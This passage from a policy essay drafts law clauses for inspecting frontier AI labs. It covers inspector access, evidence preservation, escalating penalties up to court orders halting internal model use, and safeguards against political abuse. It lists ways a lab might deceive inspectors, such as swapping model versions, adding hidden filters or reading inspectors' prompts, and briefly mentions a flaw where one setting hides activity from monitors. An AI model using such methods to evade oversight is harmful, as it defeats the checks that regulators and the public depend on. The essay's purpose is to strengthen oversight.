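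Clause 5 adapts the nuclear rule by giving inspectors whatever access any employee has, not just the access of "regular" employees. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Clause 5 goes further, as the EU's regulation can, and covers even models that only a dozen people are allowed to use. The warrant would limit each visit to named models and types of log.

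The alternative is to make labs send their weights to the government. Warner's bill would send them to the NSA, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to the Department of Energy. Officials could then test a model without the lab watching, but a government store of every lab's weights would be a very attractive target for spies. Keeping the weights at the lab avoids that risk but makes it easier for the lab to deceive inspectors, so the law's definition of "limiting" an inspection has to include deception.

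Clause 6 extends the Mine Act's duty to preserve evidence after an accident. At an AI lab the duty has to begin earlier, because the relevant logs may be gone by the time anyone notices an incident. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it would not generally require them to keep logs or old models.

Storage is affordable. If each version takes up a terabyte and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, 500 versions would cost $10,000 a month. The lab should encrypt versions it no longer uses, since a retired model can still be dangerous, and send the inspectorate a hash of each one so that nobody can later replace a version unnoticed.

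The right to private interviews comes from the nuclear rules. AI companies could use confidentiality agreements to keep staff quiet, so clause 7 overrides those agreements. If inspectors instead sent written questions to the company, lawyers would polish the answers. Workers should still be able to bring their own lawyer and refuse to incriminate themselves.

### What counts as limiting an inspection

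> Clause 8. A lab limits an inspection if it delays or withholds access, or if, without telling inspectors, it gives them a model, record or connection that differs from the one its staff use. An honest mistake is not a violation if the lab corrects it within 24 hours of discovering it.

Congress left the FDA to explain what "limits" means in guidance that binds nobody. An AI law should put both the definition and the excuse in the statute, so that a lab has fair warning. The statute should also give examples:

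- connecting inspectors to another version of the model, or to the right version with extra instructions or filters
- giving inspectors slower responses or lower usage limits than employees get
- reading inspectors' prompts to find out what they are testing
- suspending a model's internal deployment for the visit, unless the lab had already planned to
- handing over logs with runs or fields missing.

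Inspectors can measure most of these by comparing their own access with that of employees. If the model answers an engineer in two seconds and an inspector in a minute, the lab has to explain the difference. Inspectors can compare hashes to check whether the lab has substituted a different model.

The law should require proof of intent only for criminal charges, though labs would probably prefer a definition of obstruction that covers only deliberate acts. The flaw METR found shows that changing one setting can hide activity from monitors, and inspectors may never learn whether someone changed such a setting on purpose. Labs are better placed than inspectors to check these settings.

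### Penalties for a model the lab never sells

Suppose a lab sells an older model and uses a newer one to write code and design its successor. Banning sales of the newer model would cost the lab nothing, because the lab wasn't selling it. A rule like section 501(j) would be tougher, since it covers everything made at the site and could stop sales of the older model too. But the lab could still use the newer model, and a month of faster research might be worth more to it than a month of sales.

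The penalty therefore has to stop the lab from running the model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders show how to write such a ban. They can cover internal use, and they bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer break them, which could include a data-centre company. They also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Otherwise a lab could use the banned model to train a replacement. But the Secretary of Commerce can issue these orders only for an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to show if the lab won't let anyone examine the model. Clause 9 instead makes the refusal itself the ground for a ban.

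> Clause 9. If a lab refuses or limits an inspection, the following steps apply until inspectors confirm that they have full access.

| Time since inspectors asked for access | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The lab may not delete or alter any relevant record or model version |
| 24 hours | A daily fine begins, at 5% of average daily turnover or $1 million, whichever is higher |
| 3 days | The inspectorate must ask a judge to stop internal use of the model |
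| 10 days | The inspectorate must ask the judge to stop its release or sale |
| 30 days | The inspectorate must ask the judge to suspend the lab's registration, which would bar it from training, running or selling any frontier model |

When a lab refuses inspection, internal use of its models should stop first, because fines alone might not deter it. Starting with internal use also protects hospitals and other customers during the first days, so officials have less reason to hesitate. The inspectorate must apply to a judge for the order on fixed dates, but the judge can refuse or limit it if the lab has a good excuse. The lab would owe the fine only after a jury trial, and the judge could stop the fine from growing during a genuine legal dispute.

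Secret obstruction needs a harsher penalty because inspectors will often miss it. For a deliberate substitution or deletion, the law should add a one-off fine of up to 3 percent of annual turnover and make the people who ordered it criminally liable.

Other proposals have weaker penalties. Under Warner's bill, a company would get seven days to comply before the government could seek the daily fine, and officials could not block the release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A lab with $30 billion in annual turnover takes in the minimum daily fine of $100,000 in less than two minutes. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the federal evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal could not block a deployment either. Amodei, by contrast, would let the government block internal training and deployment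 as well as releases.

The last step depends on registration. The nuclear rules rely on a licence, which the NRC grants only after judging a plant safe. Under clause 9, a lab would register by listing its models and paying the levy, and could lose its registration only for obstructing inspectors. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement, but its penalty is only $10,000 a day. A full licence would give the government more leverage, but it would also give officials power over every release and require them to judge in advance which models are safe, which they can't yet do reliably.

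For labs abroad, the law can copy the FDA's treatment of foreign factories by barring US companies from hosting or reselling a lab's models until the lab admits inspectors. This would not affect a lab that sells only outside the US, and no border check can stop people from downloading weights that a developer has published.

Inspections might also slow American labs while Chinese rivals catch up. To prevent this, Amodei proposes stricter controls on chip exports and remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights. The law should exempt allied governments' inspectors from such controls, so that another order like the June 2026 directive would not shut them out.

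### Limits on political use

An inspectorate would give a hostile government another way to harass a company. In May, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found that the president's legal authority to make labs submit models for vetting was unclear. Yet in August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Leicht explains that labs are too cautious to test what would happen if they disobeyed. After the June directive against Anthropic, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) criticized the lack of a neutral way to settle such a dispute.

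Several clauses already limit this danger. Every lab gets the same minimum number of visits, extra visits need a defined trigger, and a judge reviews each warrant. The law should also forbid officials from using what they learn for any purpose except enforcing safety rules, and require the inspectorate to report every visit, and the reason for it, to Congress.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order based on that ground. An official could still try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as trade policy. An access law should include a similar safeguard for demands to enter a lab or examine its models, with an exception for ordinary criminal investigations.

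Officials can also misuse their powers politically by ignoring bad findings about a friendly company. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses giving outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models, contest findings and get answers from the supervising authority. The specialists in clause 2 should have at least the right to get answers, so that the inspectorate must explain in writing why it did not act on a warning.

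### Ten days without logs and the wrong model

Suppose inspectors ask the lab with $30 billion in turnover for the logs of an unreleased model and for access to the model. The lab hands over the logs ten days late. It provides API access on the first day, but only to an older, less capable version. The table shows what would happen under the existing laws, if they applied to AI labs on the same terms, and under the FRONTIER Act.

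| Rules | Late logs | Wrong version | Can the lab keep using the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Products from the site become unlawful to sell; up to a year in prison | The same, with up to three years in prison for intent to deceive | Yes |
| US nuclear rules | Fines of up to about $3.5 million; prison possible if wilful | A separate violation by the company and by anyone who knowingly misled inspectors | Yes, unless the NRC suspends the licence |
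| US Mine Act | Fines of up to about $189,000; a court may order access | Another citation, and possible prosecution for false statements | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | One-off fine of up to $900 million | The same ceiling | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Fines of up to $10 million | Fines of up to $10 million | Yes, unless the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

The EU's fine is the largest, but before being fined the lab would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It could also argue that the AI Act doesn't cover a model it never intended to release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would be obstructing a private verifier, who would have to describe the missing access in the next report. The maximum fines for both violations total $20 million, less than six hours of the lab's revenue.

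Under the draft clauses, the fine of about $4.1 million a day would begin after 24 hours and total about $37 million by the tenth day. On the third day, the inspectorate would ask a judge to stop the lab's engineers from using the model. If the judge agreed, the engineers would lose about a week of work with the model before the lab handed over the logs.

The logs would identify the version that staff had been using, and its hash would not match that of the version behind the API. If an engineer had connected the wrong version by mistake, the lab could correct the error within 24 hours and owe only the fines for the late logs. If someone had chosen the older version to mislead the inspectors, the lab could owe up to $900 million more, and that person could face prosecution. In either case, the judge's order would remain in force until inspectors could test the right version.

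The lab might have a reasonable excuse for part of the delay, such as having to remove customers' names from the logs, and the judge could take that into account. The lab might not have to pay the fines for years, because a jury would have to approve them first. In the first month, losing the use of the model would probably be the only penalty to affect the lab.
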